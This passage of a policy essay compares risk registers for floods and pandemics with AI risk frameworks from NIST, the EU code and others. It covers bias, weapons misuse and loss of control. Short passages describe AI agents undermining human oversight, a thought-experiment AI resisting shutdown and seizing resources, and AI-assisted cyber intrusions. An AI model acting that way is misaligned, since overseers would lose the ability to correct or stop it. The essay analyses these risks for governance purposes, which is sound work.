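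These comparisons have two serious problems. First, well-prepared countries are usually better at counting their dead. Suppose country A has a high score, suffers 1,000 deaths per million and records 90% of them, while country B has a low score, suffers 1,500 and records 30%. The official figures are 900 and 450, so A's death rate appears to be twice B's when it is actually a third lower. Second, rich countries, which tend to score well, also have more old people, who were far more likely to die of Covid-19.

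*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* addresses both problems in turn, after allowing for differences in income. Using reported deaths, the researchers associated each extra 10% on the index with 3% more deaths in the first 300 days, a difference small enough to be chance. When they corrected for missing deaths, the result was 7% fewer deaths, which could still be chance. When they also adjusted for age, it was about 10% fewer, with a plausible range from no difference to just under 20% fewer. The link was stronger in the first 100 days, at about 16% fewer deaths.

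That is weak evidence that preparation helps. The researchers also tested separate parts of the World Health Organization scores, and the score for detecting diseases had the strongest link with lower death rates. This fits what happened in South Korea, where early testing seems to have mattered a great deal.

The result also depended on when deaths were counted. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared index scores with deaths in major EU countries and the UK. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths (a correlation of 0.52). The relationship had vanished by the end of 2020 and reversed by July 2021 (−0.55). One possible reason is that the virus hit several well-connected western European countries first and reached much of eastern Europe in force only later. A study that stopped in the spring of 2020 would have measured early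 bad luck as well as preparedness.

The adjusted results describe an average across countries, so they don't show that the United States and the UK deserved their high rankings. Both had excellent scientists and plenty of plans, but the index could not measure whether leaders would use them well or soon enough. It could not predict that American officials would distribute a faulty test, or that British ministers would abandon their flu strategy soon after the pandemic began. For the same reason, a catastrophe programme that scores well for its documents may still fail.

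### How much four cases can tell us

Four cases can show that a separate programme can succeed or fail, but not how often either happens. These cases are also easy to notice. People write about South Korea because it did well in 2020, and reporters covered the pandemic office because its staff left. A small programme that has quietly done its job since the 1990s would not get that attention.

The dangers differ as much as the programmes do. Asteroids follow predictable paths, and no company or foreign government objects when NASA looks for them. The search also has public support. The NASA Office of Inspector General cites a survey in which six in ten Americans called monitoring asteroids a top priority for NASA. An agency that had to find dangerous viruses, or dangerous software in private hands, would find it much harder to set a target and measure its progress.

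We also don't know how the same work would have gone without the separation. NASA might have found most of the large asteroids with money from its general astronomy budget, and South Korea's memory of MERS might have produced fast testing under its ordinary disaster law. The cases do suggest that the work depends on staff and equipment more than on a separate name or list. NASA had telescopes and people to run them, while the pandemic office had a legal mandate but went a year with nobody to carry it out. A better test would take every programme that a government set up for a rare danger over, say, 20 years, including forgotten ones, and count how many still had staff and money a decade later.

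## How do AI frameworks list bias beside weapons and loss of control?

Most AI frameworks name bias and weapons misuse in one document, but none of the main published ones scores them on a common scale, the way the UK register scores floods and pandemics. The European Union's 2025 code for makers of powerful AI models separates them most clearly. Companies that sign it must always assess weapons misuse and loss of control, but they must fully assess discrimination only if they decide that their model could cause it on a very large scale.

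### NIST's twelve risks

The US government's standards body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* in 2023 as a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It is organised around seven qualities of a trustworthy system rather than a list of dangers. One of the seven is fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. None mentions weapons, but safety is also one of the seven, and a system that helped someone make nerve gas would not be safe.

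The guide divides the work into four functions. An organisation governs by setting policies and assigning responsibilities, maps its risks by working out what could go wrong, measures them and then manages them.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known as the Generative AI Profile, is a companion document released in July 2024. It lists twelve risks of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content. They include both help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and harmful bias. The rest include false answers, privacy, damage to the environment, misinformation, hacking, copyright and sexual abuse images.

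NIST's profile lists its twelve risks alphabetically, so weapons come first, under "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and bias comes sixth, under "Harmful Bias". A hurried reader could easily mistake this order for a ranking. NIST defines risk as likelihood combined with severity, much as British officials do, but it estimates neither for any of the twelve, so the profile doesn't show how the risks compare.

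NIST's profile does not list loss of control. NIST limited the profile to risks that already had some evidence behind them and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. The UK register also excludes some dangers at the start, but based on their likelihood. An evidence requirement is more likely to exclude a danger without precedent, which may then stay off the list until something has gone wrong.

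The rule didn't keep out weapons misuse, even though the studies available to NIST had found that chatbots gave would-be attackers little more help than a search engine. Researchers had at least tested the danger, so there was evidence to discuss. (Models have improved a great deal since July 2024, and that finding is now old.)

Some of the advice would help in a loss of control anyway. NIST suggests that organisations make sure they can switch their systems off, decide in advance what would justify doing so, and agree whom to tell. This is all-hazards planning, since an off switch works the same way whether a system is leaking medical records or ignoring its instructions. An off switch may not be enough to stop a system that has copied itself elsewhere.

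### Bias and weapons misuse, step by step

A hypothetical company builds a general chatbot and sells it to employers, who use it to shortlist job applicants. The company decides to follow the Generative AI Profile for both risks.

The company starts with much better evidence on bias than on weapons. NIST points out that image generators show too few women when asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors or judges, and that a language model may work less well in some dialects. On weapons, NIST mostly describes what AI might make possible in future.

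Bias is also easier to measure. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and the chatbot shortlists 200 of the men and 140 of the women. Those rates, 20% and 14%, fail the demographic parity test, which requires equal rates for both groups. But more of the men may have been qualified, so the equal opportunity test compares only qualified applicants. If each group had 250 qualified applicants, and the chatbot shortlisted 150 of those men and 110 of those women, the rates would be 60% and 44%, so the gap would remain.

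A stricter test, equalized odds, also compares unqualified applicants. The chatbot shortlisted 50 of the 750 unqualified men (6.7%) and 30 of the 750 unqualified women (4%), so men had an advantage here too. NIST suggests using all three tests where they suit the purpose, and asking the people affected, but it doesn't specify how large a gap is acceptable.

For weapons, the company should write a test plan before it develops a highly capable model. It should check how the chatbot handles requests for help making a weapon, and whether users can get around its refusals. It should also look for dangerous information in the training data and, where appropriate, remove it. NIST recommends bringing in national security specialists when a system may raise such risks.

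| Step | Algorithmic bias | Weapons misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in 2024 | Documented in existing systems | Little extra help found in early studies |
| Main tests | Compare results across groups | Try to obtain dangerous help |
| People to involve | Affected communities | National security specialists |
| Limit | Company decides | Company decides |
| Response suggested | Correct the data or outputs, and keep monitoring | Block dangerous answers, and have a plan to halt the system |

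Nothing in the middle or right-hand column is compulsory. A company that finds a 16-point gap between qualified men and women, or finds that a chatbot explains how to culture a pathogen, has to act only if the result exceeds its own risk tolerance or breaks some other law.

NIST labels each suggested action with the risks it addresses. Of 212 actions, 57 are labeled for bias and 31 for weapons, including 14 labeled for both.

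| Function | All actions | Labelled bias | Labelled weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 58 | 12 | 13 |
| Map | 39 | 9 | 4 |
| Measure | 72 | 24 | 9 |
| Manage | 43 | 12 | 5 |

NIST labels more of its suggestions with bias than with weapons. Much of the difference comes from measurement, where a company can do more about bias, so the totals are weak evidence that bias crowds out weapons. The more drastic suggestions are labeled with weapons. They include minimum standards that a system must meet before release, a plan to stop development, and protection for employees who report a danger to the public. NIST labels none of these three with bias, although a company could reasonably apply them to bias too.

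The two risks could compete for resources within the 14 shared actions. These include independent evaluation, which NIST wants to be proportionate to the risks, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. If our imaginary company pays for 1,000 hours of red-teaming, the hours spent on job applications leave fewer for pathogens. The profile encourages companies to consider likelihood and severity when they divide up their resources, but lets them decide the split.

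### How NIST's approach has changed

In the same month as the profile, NIST's AI Safety Institute released a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a document on the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. NIST therefore addressed weapons misuse both in the mixed list, which also included copyright, and in separate guidance.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to revise the 2023 framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST was still working on the revision in August 2026. As NIST describes it, the instruction doesn't mention algorithmic bias, so an editor could delete advice about building diverse teams but keep a test of whether a hiring tool rejects qualified women. A cautious editor might delete both.

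This would be a poor test of whether a shorter list helps with catastrophes, because the White House objected to some entries on political grounds and the instruction doesn't move any staff or money to the risks that remain. In April 2026, NIST also announced a concept note on its *AI Risk Management Framework* web page for a new profile on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The profile would add guidance for that setting instead of rearranging the general list.

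ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers of the most advanced models. The document is devoted to a risk close to loss of control, in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, act without instruction in ways that undermine the rules or human oversight.

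Under the practices, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down and confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work. They should also notify the government. The practices cover incidents during training and testing, so they wouldn't necessarily help a hospital whose AI system misbehaved after release. ExecutiveGov notes that they draw on NIST's existing advice for handling cyber attacks, and the two documents share much of their method.

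NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a bulletin of 22 October, introduces draft guidance that would mix risks more thoroughly inside organisations by putting AI in one portfolio with cyber security, privacy, supply chains and other technology risks. Organisations would describe each risk by its effect on their finances, reputation and ability to do their job, so that executives could compare it with non-technical risks and divide resources between them.

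Everyday risks could crowd out catastrophic ones here, because a company usually counts only its own losses. Suppose our chatbot company has a 10% chance each year of paying $5 million over biased hiring, an average cost of $500,000 a year. It also has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that someone uses the chatbot in an attack that destroys the company, which is worth $1 billion. That average cost is only $10,000 a year, so bias would rank higher by a factor of 50, even if the attack killed thousands of people. The company would not see this problem by comparing dollars alone, but it could correct for it by setting a separate limit for harm to the public.

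### Where discrimination falls in the EU code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". This roughly means a danger that comes from the most advanced capabilities, has a large effect across the EU and can spread widely. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show that it complies with the Act by other means.

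The code names four risks that every company covered by its safety chapter must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to assess four systemic risks, which are loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Discrimination is listed separately, with threats to privacy, mental health, the environment and democratic processes, among the examples companies must consider when they look for other systemic risks. If a company decides that discrimination by its model would be systemic, it must treat it much like the four, but otherwise it doesn't have to take that risk any further.

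The drafters put large-scale discrimination on the main list in their first draft, in November 2024. By the third draft, in March 2025, they had moved it to the list of risks for companies to consider. Civil society groups objected that this made protection of fundamental rights optional.

There is a reasonable case for the move. The AI Act has separate rules, with a later start date, for AI in hiring and other sensitive uses. It is also often better to look for bias in the employer's tool than in the general model it is built on, because a developer can't test every shortlist its customers might produce.

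But bias can also begin in the general model. NIST uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for what happens when many organisations rely on the same model for decisions such as hiring and lending. A woman wrongly rejected by one employer's tool can apply elsewhere, but if 1,000 employers use the same model, all of them may wrongly reject her. That looks much more like a systemic risk, and no single employer would see the pattern.

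For each systemic risk, a company must consider how the harm could happen, test the model and judge whether the risk is acceptable. The company sets its own risk tiers, usually based on what the model can do. For weapons, a model in a low tier might be able to summarise a textbook, while one in a high tier might be able to guide a novice through steps that normally need an expert. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to reduce it or hold the model back. The code therefore sets a much firmer condition for action than anything in NIST's profile.

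The tiers for one risk have no fixed relation to the tiers for another. A model could be in the second tier for weapons and the third for cyber attacks, and this would not mean that the cyber risk is greater. The code thus avoids the UK grid's awkward comparisons between unlike dangers. But it gives regulators no simple way to compare two companies, since each can define its tiers differently.

Companies must make particular people responsible for systemic risks and give them enough staff, money and computing power. They must also normally bring in independent evaluators unless, for example, a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. These requirements don't create a public fund or set how much goes to each risk. If a company decides that discrimination is a systemic risk, work on it will draw on the same safety team as work on weapons misuse.

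The code also covers discrimination in its rules for reporting serious incidents. A company has to report to regulators within two days if the incident severely disrupted critical infrastructure, ten days if someone died, and 15 days if it breached laws protecting fundamental rights, which can include unlawful discrimination. The code puts both kinds of harm in one reporting system but sets shorter deadlines for the more urgent ones.

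### Lists that tell nobody to act

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on general-purpose AI for governments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and around 100 experts contributed to each of its two full editions, published in January 2025 and February 2026. The report lists risks together under three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. It doesn't rank them or recommend particular policies.

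The 2025 report gave bias its own section under malfunctions, next to loss of control. The 2026 report covered only "emerging risks" at the frontier of what AI can do, so it dropped that section and those on privacy, copyright and the environment. It kept loss of control, biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and jobs, and added a section on human autonomy.

The 2025 edition covered both bias and loss of control, so the report did not need to drop bias to include loss of control. The 2026 edition does not claim that bias has become less serious. Its narrower scope may have left more room and time for the remaining risks, but a minister who reads only that edition will learn little about a harm that is already common.

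In a footnote to its 2024 profile, NIST borrowed from the interim edition of the same report to suggest that organisations could sort the twelve risks into technical failures, misuse by people and effects on society. Bias would go in the first group and weapons in the second. That makes some sense, because engineers can often fix a technical failure, whereas someone who wants a weapon will look for a way round any fix.

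The AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere launched in 2024, is a database of risks collected from existing lists. It began with 777 risks from 43 documents and had more than 1,600 by 2025. The researchers classify each risk by cause, recording whether a person or an AI system is responsible, whether the harm is intended and whether it happens before or after the system's release. They also sort the risks into seven subjects, with discrimination, mass-casualty weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals each under a different subject.

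A company could use the database to find gaps in its own register, by checking it against the list of subjects and noticing, for example, that it had left out weapons. But the number of entries reflects how often people have written about a danger, not how dangerous it is. If 30 documents mention biased hiring and three mention a particular kind of loss of control, the difference reflects the writers' interests. The database doesn't assign likelihoods to the risks or make anyone responsible for reducing them, so it isn't a risk register in the usual sense.

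### The British government's AI risk register

In February 2024 the UK government announced an AI risk register for the whole economy. It was meant to give departments and regulators a common account of AI risks and to reveal dangers that no regulator covered. For example, an AI agent that ignored its instructions might fall outside the remits of the equality and data protection regulators, even though a biased hiring tool might concern both. Ministers planned to consult selected experts on the register that year.

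In the same announcement, officials described three broad kinds of AI risk: harm to society, which included bias; misuse, which included weapons; and autonomy, which included loss of control. The announcement doesn't show whether they organized the register the same way, though it would be natural.

The register seems to have survived the change of government after the July 2024 general election, since Dan Jarvis referred to it in his February 2026 answer to Parliament on loss of control. No public edition appears to exist, so outsiders can't tell whether officials score bias and loss of control on one scale, which scenarios they use or whether anyone outside government has challenged them.

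Some secrecy is understandable, because a detailed misuse scenario could give attackers ideas. The government faced the same problem with its national risk assessment but still publishes a version of it. Without a public version of the AI register, regulators and local planners who lack access can't use it to prepare.

The EU code has more in common with the UK's national register than any other AI framework with a public text. The code gives people responsibility for particular risks and invites outside challenge, but each company scores its own risks.

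| List | Common scale | Worst-case scenario | Named owner | External challenge | Link to resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Risk Register | Yes, for likelihood and impact | Yes, excluding extremes | One department per risk | Outside experts review scores | Planning targets and exercises, but no set budget |
| NIST profile | No | No | Company chooses | Suggested | Suggested, by likelihood and severity |
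| EU code | No, tiers differ by risk and company | Scenarios required, but not a standard worst case | Company must assign people | Usually required | Company must provide enough |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | No | No | None | Expert and government reviewers | None |
| MIT repository | No | No | None | Not for individual risk scores, as it has none | None |
| UK AI risk register | Not public | Includes loss-of-control scenarios, details not public | Science department keeps the register | Consultation planned in 2024, outcome unclear | Not public |

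## How far does the record of risk registers carry over to AI?

The record of risk registers carries over to AI only partly. If British officials tried to put a biased hiring tool, an AI-assisted attack on a water system and a loss of control over AI on their risk matrix, only the water attack would fit. The record is more useful on how people prepare for risks than on how they score them, because an AI danger needs an owner, a realistic scenario and a budget as much as a flood does. But companies create the dangers of AI and can choose to stop creating them, while nobody can choose to stop a flood.

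### The case for one list

Researchers who study the harms of AI have largely split into two communities. Those in AI ethics mostly study fairness, accountability and AI's immediate effects on society, while those in AI safety mostly try to anticipate dangers from more capable systems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found significant overlap between the two, since both worry about transparency, reproducible results and weak governance. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) argues that they should share research programmes and venues.

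Sharing safeguards could save money. Suppose it costs £2 million to give outside auditors secure access to a model and keep records of its faults, and £1 million to test for each risk. Separate programmes for bias and weapons would cost £6 million in total, while a joint one would cost £4 million. The saving matters less when the specialised work is expensive. If each set of tests cost £10 million, a joint programme would cost £22 million instead of £24 million.

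Methods can also move between work on social risks and work on existential risks. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) gives the example of interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its answers. Concern about social risks such as unfair decisions led researchers to work on models that people could understand. Others now examine the inner workings of large models because they worry about existential risks.

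Present harms may also reveal weak controls before something worse happens. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that catastrophic and ordinary AI harms have a lot in common, and that people with broader social and technical expertise could plausibly find ways to reduce both. The paper objects to defining AI safety to cover only future catastrophes, because that would shut experts on present harms out of political debate.

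For example, suppose a company's software screens a million job applicants, half of them women, and passes 20% of the men but only 18% of the women, so 10,000 fewer women than men pass. If the company hasn't noticed that gap, it probably won't notice one user in a million getting help with a pathogen. Noticing the gap would be weaker evidence that it can handle the rarer risk, because it could fix its hiring tool and still know nothing about pathogens. Similarly, British officials could trace the contacts of a patient with a rare disease when there were only a few, but not the contacts of thousands of patients.

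A joint list might also win broader political support. A politician whose constituents complain about unfair hiring software has little reason to spend time on a bill about rogue AI, but might back one that requires companies to test for both problems. *What Is AI Safety?* also warns that a narrow focus on future catastrophes would let developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

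*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, provides some indirect evidence for the political argument. The experts chose their three biggest concerns from 24 AI risks, and only 26.8% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyber attacks. A campaign about any single risk would therefore leave out the main concerns of most of these experts. They aren't typical voters, though, and it is much easier to agree on a long list than on what to fund first.

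### The case for separate lists

The British government has already separated some of its work on AI risks. In a February letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Peter Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, explained why he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would study serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, and would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He said other programmes in his department dealt with bias, including one that supported new ways to reduce discrimination.

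One argument for handling everyday and catastrophic AI risks separately is that they require different expertise. Kyle wanted the institute to work closely with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre. Judging whether a chatbot's instructions for growing a pathogen would work takes laboratory knowledge and perhaps a security clearance, while testing a hiring tool takes knowledge of statistics and employment law. In a team of ten with five specialists of each kind, neither group can do much to check the other's work.

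The evidence also differs between everyday and catastrophic AI risks. According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, ethics researchers have long worked on tangible harms, while safety researchers have mostly tried to anticipate what AI might become capable of. A bias researcher can examine last month's rejected applicants, but a researcher studying loss of control often has to invent a test for behaviour that would be too dangerous to wait for. Kyle also wanted the institute to look beyond today's security risks to dangers from the models themselves.

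Teams that work on rare harms also have no yearly results to defend their budgets with, which is one reason the White House pandemic office was so easy to neglect. If a team halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, a finance minister would most likely see ten years without a catastrophe either way, while a team working on bias could report each year how far it had narrowed the gap between men and women. Hallett's point that politicians prefer the problem in front of them would apply strongly if the two teams shared a budget.

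However, Kyle also gave the institute everyday harms to study, such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and set up a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. The institute studies AI-generated scams that take people's savings, but not biased software that loses people their jobs. Its list therefore mixes everyday and rare harms, but only within security. Kyle also said the change matched public expectations, but his letter cited no survey.

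### Three AI risks on the UK matrix

We can test the scoring method by placing three AI risks on the UK matrix. The figures below are illustrative, except for the official bands and the government's score for an attack on water infrastructure.

The hiring tool from the earlier example passes 100,000 men and 90,000 women every year. This example assumes that both groups are equally qualified. If employers held the same 190,000 interviews but treated everyone equally, 95,000 women would get one, so 5,000 women miss an interview because of the tool. If one interview in five leads to a job with a salary of £30,000, women lose 1,000 jobs and £30 million in pay.

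Officials would struggle to give a likelihood to the harm from a hiring tool that denies women interviews. The harm is a continuing condition, like climate change, rather than an event, so it would stay in the top likelihood column whether the tool denied interviews to 50 women or 5,000.

The impact is also hard to score. A loss of £30 million falls in the second economic band, but employers still fill the 1,000 jobs and pay the salaries to men instead, so the cost to the national economy could be close to zero even though the women have lost a great deal.

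Officials could invent an event to score, such as newspapers exposing the tool's discrimination, but they would then be scoring the scandal instead of the discrimination. Suppose the chance of discovery within five years is 10% if nobody checks the tool and 60% if auditors test it every year. Annual testing would move the risk from the second-highest likelihood column to the highest, so the country would appear to be in more danger because auditors were checking the tool.

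The water attack is much easier to place, because the 2026 register already includes one. In the official scenario, an attacker uses destructive software to make a water company lose control of its equipment, and recovery takes several months. Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood of 5–25% and a moderate impact, with up to 200 deaths and 400 other casualties.

Officials also have past cases to study. According to The Record, a cyber security news site, attacks on water companies very rarely interrupt supplies, although one did in a remote part of Ireland's west coast. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an intrusion at a Mexican water utility in which the attacker used commercial AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

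The Mexican case is early evidence of what AI adds to a cyberattack. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), a bulletin for the water industry, reports that the AI identified a connection to the industrial control equipment as a valuable target without being explicitly told to look for such equipment. The AI then tried to guess passwords and failed. The case shows that AI can help an attacker find a target, but not that it can help an attacker cut off a city's water.

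The matrix would hide most of AI's contribution anyway. Suppose the chance of a serious attack over two years is 8% without AI and 12% with it. Both figures fall in the 5–25% band, so the attack's position on the matrix would be the same. Even if AI tripled the chance to 24%, the position wouldn't change. The increase may not matter to engineers who have to restore the water supply, but an official deciding whether to restrict a model would want to know about it.

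Loss of control is harder to classify. A January 2026 House of Lords Library briefing describes two ways it might happen. In the passive version, people stop supervising AI properly because its decisions are too fast or complicated, or because they trust it too much. This could develop over years, like a chronic risk. In the active version, AI systems themselves undermine human control, which might be a sudden emergency.

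The library's briefing also says that the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control are highly uncertain. Suppose three officials estimate the chance of a serious event within five years at 0.1%, 3% and 30%, which fall in the first, third and fifth columns. The average is 11%, which falls in the fourth column, though none of them chose it. If they instead took the cube root of the product of the three numbers, a common way to combine estimates that differ this much, they would get about 2%, which falls in the third column.

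The impact has no agreed upper limit either. In the House of Lords, a peer quoted the AI Security Institute's warning about a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" in the worst case. A reasonable worst-case scenario should exclude highly unlikely extremes, but officials can't tell which outcomes are highly unlikely if their estimates of the likelihood differ by a factor of 300.

| | Hiring tool | Water attack | Loss of control |
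|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative harm | 5,000 women a year miss an interview | 100 deaths | From brief disruption to human extinction |
| Likelihood | Already happening | 12% in two years | 0.1% to 30% in five years |
| Likelihood score | None that means much | 4 | Anywhere from 1 to 5 |
| Impact score | 2 for lost pay, but close to zero for the economy | 3 | No agreed score, and no ceiling |

Officials could still write a limited scenario for loss of control, in which AI agents spread through several companies' computers and engineers need ten days to remove them. It would leave out the worst outcomes but give planners something to rehearse. The government has already commissioned advice from RAND on such an emergency. According to the library's briefing, one of the main recommendations was that governments and developers should agree on how to define and detect loss of control. Others covered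 when to raise the alarm and how to contain the system. Planners could work on both without agreeing on how likely loss of control is.

Asking more experts doesn't solve the scoring problem. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts estimated the chance that each of the 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030. The researchers defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or equally serious harm to something like democracy. For misaligned AI, which pursues goals that people didn't intend, the average estimate was about 17% if governments and companies carried on as usual and 9% if they made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

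With those efforts, the estimates for all 24 risks, including discrimination, were between 5% and about 12%. If officials gave every such catastrophe the top impact score, all 24 would be in the same square of the UK matrix as a pandemic, and a minister could see that experts were worried about all of them but not which to address first.

The researchers warn that these figures show what experts believe, not how often such catastrophes happen. They also doubt that the thresholds for different harms are equivalent. Covid-19, for example, caused far fewer than a million recorded deaths in the UK, but its estimated cost to the government is several times the financial threshold. Two experts could therefore imagine the same event and disagree about whether it was a catastrophe because one counted deaths and the other counted money.

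### Where AI differs from floods and pandemics

Officials could use past flu pandemics to make a rough first estimate of the yearly chance of another, but they have no such record for an AI catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose people have used powerful AI agents widely for two years without a national disaster. Even if the chance of a disaster were 50% a year, there would be a one in four chance of seeing none in two years. We could also learn little from those years about more capable agents released in the third.

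This weakens the case for copying the UK's likelihood scores but strengthens the lesson about scenarios. People planning for AI could easily base their only scenario on the first serious incident, as British officials did with SARS.

Discrimination causes a loss, as a flood does, but it also breaks a legal and moral duty to the person who suffers it. An employer who rejects a woman because of her sex can't usually defend the decision by showing that she soon found a better job. A risk matrix encourages people to tolerate any risk with a low enough score, which is sensible for a minor flood but much less so for a breach of someone's rights.

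Kasirzadeh, drawing on work by the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, contrasts two models of regulation. One weighs costs and benefits and often struggles with harms that are hard to quantify, while the other relies on public participation and open decisions. Rights can be scored, and the study of 272 experts included a category for human and civil rights. But officials would still have to decide how many unfair rejections equal one death, and few people would trust the answer. This strengthens the case against a common scale, but it is no reason to keep bias and weapons out of the same document.

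Developers have more control over AI than anyone has over a rising river, because they can delay or withdraw a model. The 272 experts rated the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers at 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk, and rated governments and regulators about the same. They typically rated affected members of the public 4 or 5 for vulnerability but only 2 or 3 for responsibility.

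Flood planning is therefore a poor model for AI in this respect, because most of it is about coping with water that will come anyway. In pandemic planning, British officials prepared to manage deaths that they wrongly treated as unavoidable. That mistake would be even less excusable for a product that a company has chosen to build. The banks that charged their traders in advance for rare risks are a closer precedent, because they made the people who created a risk pay for it.

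An AI developer can switch off a model on its own computers but can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. It may also worry that if it stops, a competitor will carry on. The experts rated competition between developers among the five most severe of the 24 risks, with about a 17% chance of leading to a catastrophe within five years. If every company gives this reason for not stopping, someone outside the companies has to decide whether they should.

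The UK register changes slowly. Tech Monitor said in 2023 that it comes out every two years, although the previous edition had appeared in 2020. The latest two editions were 18 months apart. Writing in February 2025, Kyle saw a clear upward trend over the same period in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security.

Even a careful assessment can go out of date between editions. In January 2026 the House of Lords Library reported that experts agreed AI systems couldn't yet undermine human control, though some systems had begun to show rudimentary versions of the necessary abilities. Six months later, Hugging Face suffered an attack that OpenAI attributed to its own agents. Anyone planning in August for a loss of control would have wanted a newer assessment, even if the experts had been right in January.

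AI changes quickly, which weakens the case for copying the register's timetable. It also makes it riskier to leave a plan unchanged for more than eight years, as officials did with the 2011 flu strategy. Assessments of everyday harms can go out of date too. If a software company replaces the model behind its hiring tool in March, an audit from January no longer shows whether the tool treats women fairly. A rule that requires new tests after every major change would help with both bias and weapons risks.

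### Can everyday harms build up to a catastrophe?

Existing ill health made Covid-19 deadlier, and everyday harms from AI might similarly make a later catastrophe worse. Kasirzadeh develops a version of this idea by distinguishing two kinds of existential risk from AI.

A decisive risk is the possibility of a sudden, large-scale event that causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In the standard thought experiment, someone tells a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, to make as many paperclips as possible. The system seizes the resources it needs and stops anyone from switching it off. The catastrophe has a single cause, and each success makes the system harder to stop.

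An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller disruptions. Each one weakens society's ability to recover, until an event society might once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Several AI systems contribute, and none has to be superintelligent or have the goal of taking over.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch their citizens constantly, and fakes are so common that people no longer know what to believe. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, people riot, and governments can't restore order because nobody trusts them. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

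Some invented numbers show why the earlier damage would matter. Suppose the chance of such an attack is 1% a year. If a healthy society has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to recover, the yearly chance of collapse is 1 in 100,000. If earlier damage raises the chance of failing to recover to 1 in 20, the yearly chance of collapse rises to 1 in 2,000, which is 50 times higher. The attack's likelihood score on a risk matrix would stay the same, because the attack is no more likely.

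Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation, so a failure in one place can quickly spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. This is a good answer to anyone who expects a collapse to stay local, but it is less convincing on whether the damage would be permanent. Connections can also help people recover. Most economies recovered from the first shock of Covid-19, and scientists in different countries worked together on vaccines.

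She also answers the criticism that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She thinks admitting the complexity is an advantage, because it encourages people to look for early warning signs and test her hypothesis with computer simulations. But until someone does that work, it is hard to say what would count against it, since almost any social problem could weaken society a little.

The harms also differ in how directly they could contribute to a catastrophe. Suppose officials send a flood warning to 100,000 people and 10% think it is fake. If years of AI-generated fakes raise that share to 30%, another 20,000 people may stay home. Biased hiring is much harder to connect to a failed power grid. Kasirzadeh includes discriminatory profiling in her scenario, but it contributes much less to the collapse than the cyber attack, the economic crisis and the loss of trust. She also accepts that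 some social risks have no existential implications.

Biased hiring deserves attention whether or not it is connected to extinction. *What Is AI Safety?* objects to defining AI safety as only preventing future catastrophes, because people who work on present systems would then have to justify their work by showing that it reduces those catastrophes. A bias team in that position might spend its time on speculative links to a power cut instead of helping the 5,000 women who missed an interview.

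Kasirzadeh would have different bodies deal with decisive and accumulative risks. For decisive risks, she proposes central oversight of advanced AI, with international monitoring and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of specialised bodies that watch different parts of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for dangers that spread between banks. These bodies would need to know when the combined damage was approaching a critical level, but she leaves open how to measure that.
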